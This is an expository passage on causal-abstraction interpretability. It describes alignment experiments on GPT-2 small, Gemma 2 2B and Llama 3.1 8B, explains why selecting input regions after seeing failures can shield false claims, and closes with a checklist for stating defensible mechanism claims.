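In the first experiment, GPT-2 small learned to compute (P AND Q) OR R, where P, Q and R are simple comparisons, each true half the time. The researchers began with an algorithm that stores only the final answer, and it scored 78% at an early position in the network. The method divided the inputs by whether P AND Q was true, which suggests that the position carries only R. If P, Q and R are independent, copying R alone would score 81% on average, close to the 78% result.

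The score was high in both regions, but it is informative only where P AND Q is false. Where P AND Q is true, the final answer is always true, so copying should never change it, and a unit with no effect on the answer would also score high. The division was useful mainly as a clue. It led the researchers to add P AND Q to the algorithm as a separate variable, and they found a nearly perfect alignment for it elsewhere in the network. Repeating the procedure separated P from Q, so they arrived at (P AND Q) OR R rather than the logically equivalent (P OR R) AND (Q OR R).

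The second experiment gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who filled the cup. The algorithm stores the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of input pairs were connected, and the good region consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. On unseen inputs, a rule based on position alone selected a region with 90% accuracy, while a classifier based on features of the network's activations reached 98%. The position rule is less accurate but supports a clearer claim, because anyone can tell whether it applies without looking inside the network. The region also has some independent support, because earlier researchers had found by hand that the algorithm works at the edges of the list and fails in the middle.

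In the third experiment, the researchers tried to isolate a city's language from its country, continent and time zone in Llama 3.1 8B. The alignment scored only 14.3% on held-out data. It scored about 98% within two regions, one where most cities speak English and one where most speak Spanish. But copying "English" from one English-speaking city to another should leave the language unchanged, so these high scores are no evidence that the network stores language in the proposed place. The researchers conclude that the alignment separates a few large groups of cities and does not capture language in general.

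Choosing the region after seeing the failures can therefore protect a false claim. In the extreme case, the region is the set of inputs on which the claim succeeds, so no failure can count against the claim. Searching for the largest region makes this worse because it favours inputs on which nothing changes, such as the six inputs with S = 0 in the test of H1 alone.

A narrowed claim is more credible if researchers can describe the region without referring to the test results, if the high-level variable varies within it, and if the claim holds on new inputs from the region. Classifiers help with the third condition, but they can also learn to recognise inputs on which the test is uninformative. Success within regions also doesn't establish what happens when the base input comes from one region and the source input from another.

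### What a defensible claim must state

In a checklist, Asiaee asks researchers to state the input and intervention distributions, the score and a confidence range. Asiaee also asks for corrections if they chose interventions adaptively or selected the best of many candidates. Even a reliable estimate, Asiaee adds, does not show whether the abstraction captures the causal structure of interest. A constitution claim must therefore also address at least the baseline and the unmapped variables. For the two-copy network with its inert unit, a complete claim could read as follows.

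| What to state | The claim for H1 and H2 |
|---|---|
| Allowed interventions | Copying H1 and H2 together from any of the eight inputs |
| Distribution | All 64 base-source pairs, equally likely |
| Metric | Whether the network and the algorithm give the same output |
| Baseline | An inert unit agrees on 62.5% of pairs |
| Unmapped variables | Setting H3 to 0 or 1 never changes the output |
| Bound | No failures in a complete test, so the error on this set is 0 |

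These statements support the claim that H1 and H2 together carry S on the network's eight inputs. To claim that both are parts of the mechanism, we also need the results for each unit. Copying either H1 or H2 alone changes the output on 12 of the 64 input pairs, and copying H3 alone never does. The claim does not extend to states in which H1 and H2 differ, where the algorithm fails.

For a trained network, the last row would usually contain a confidence bound and the weaker bound for the interventions that change the high-level variable.
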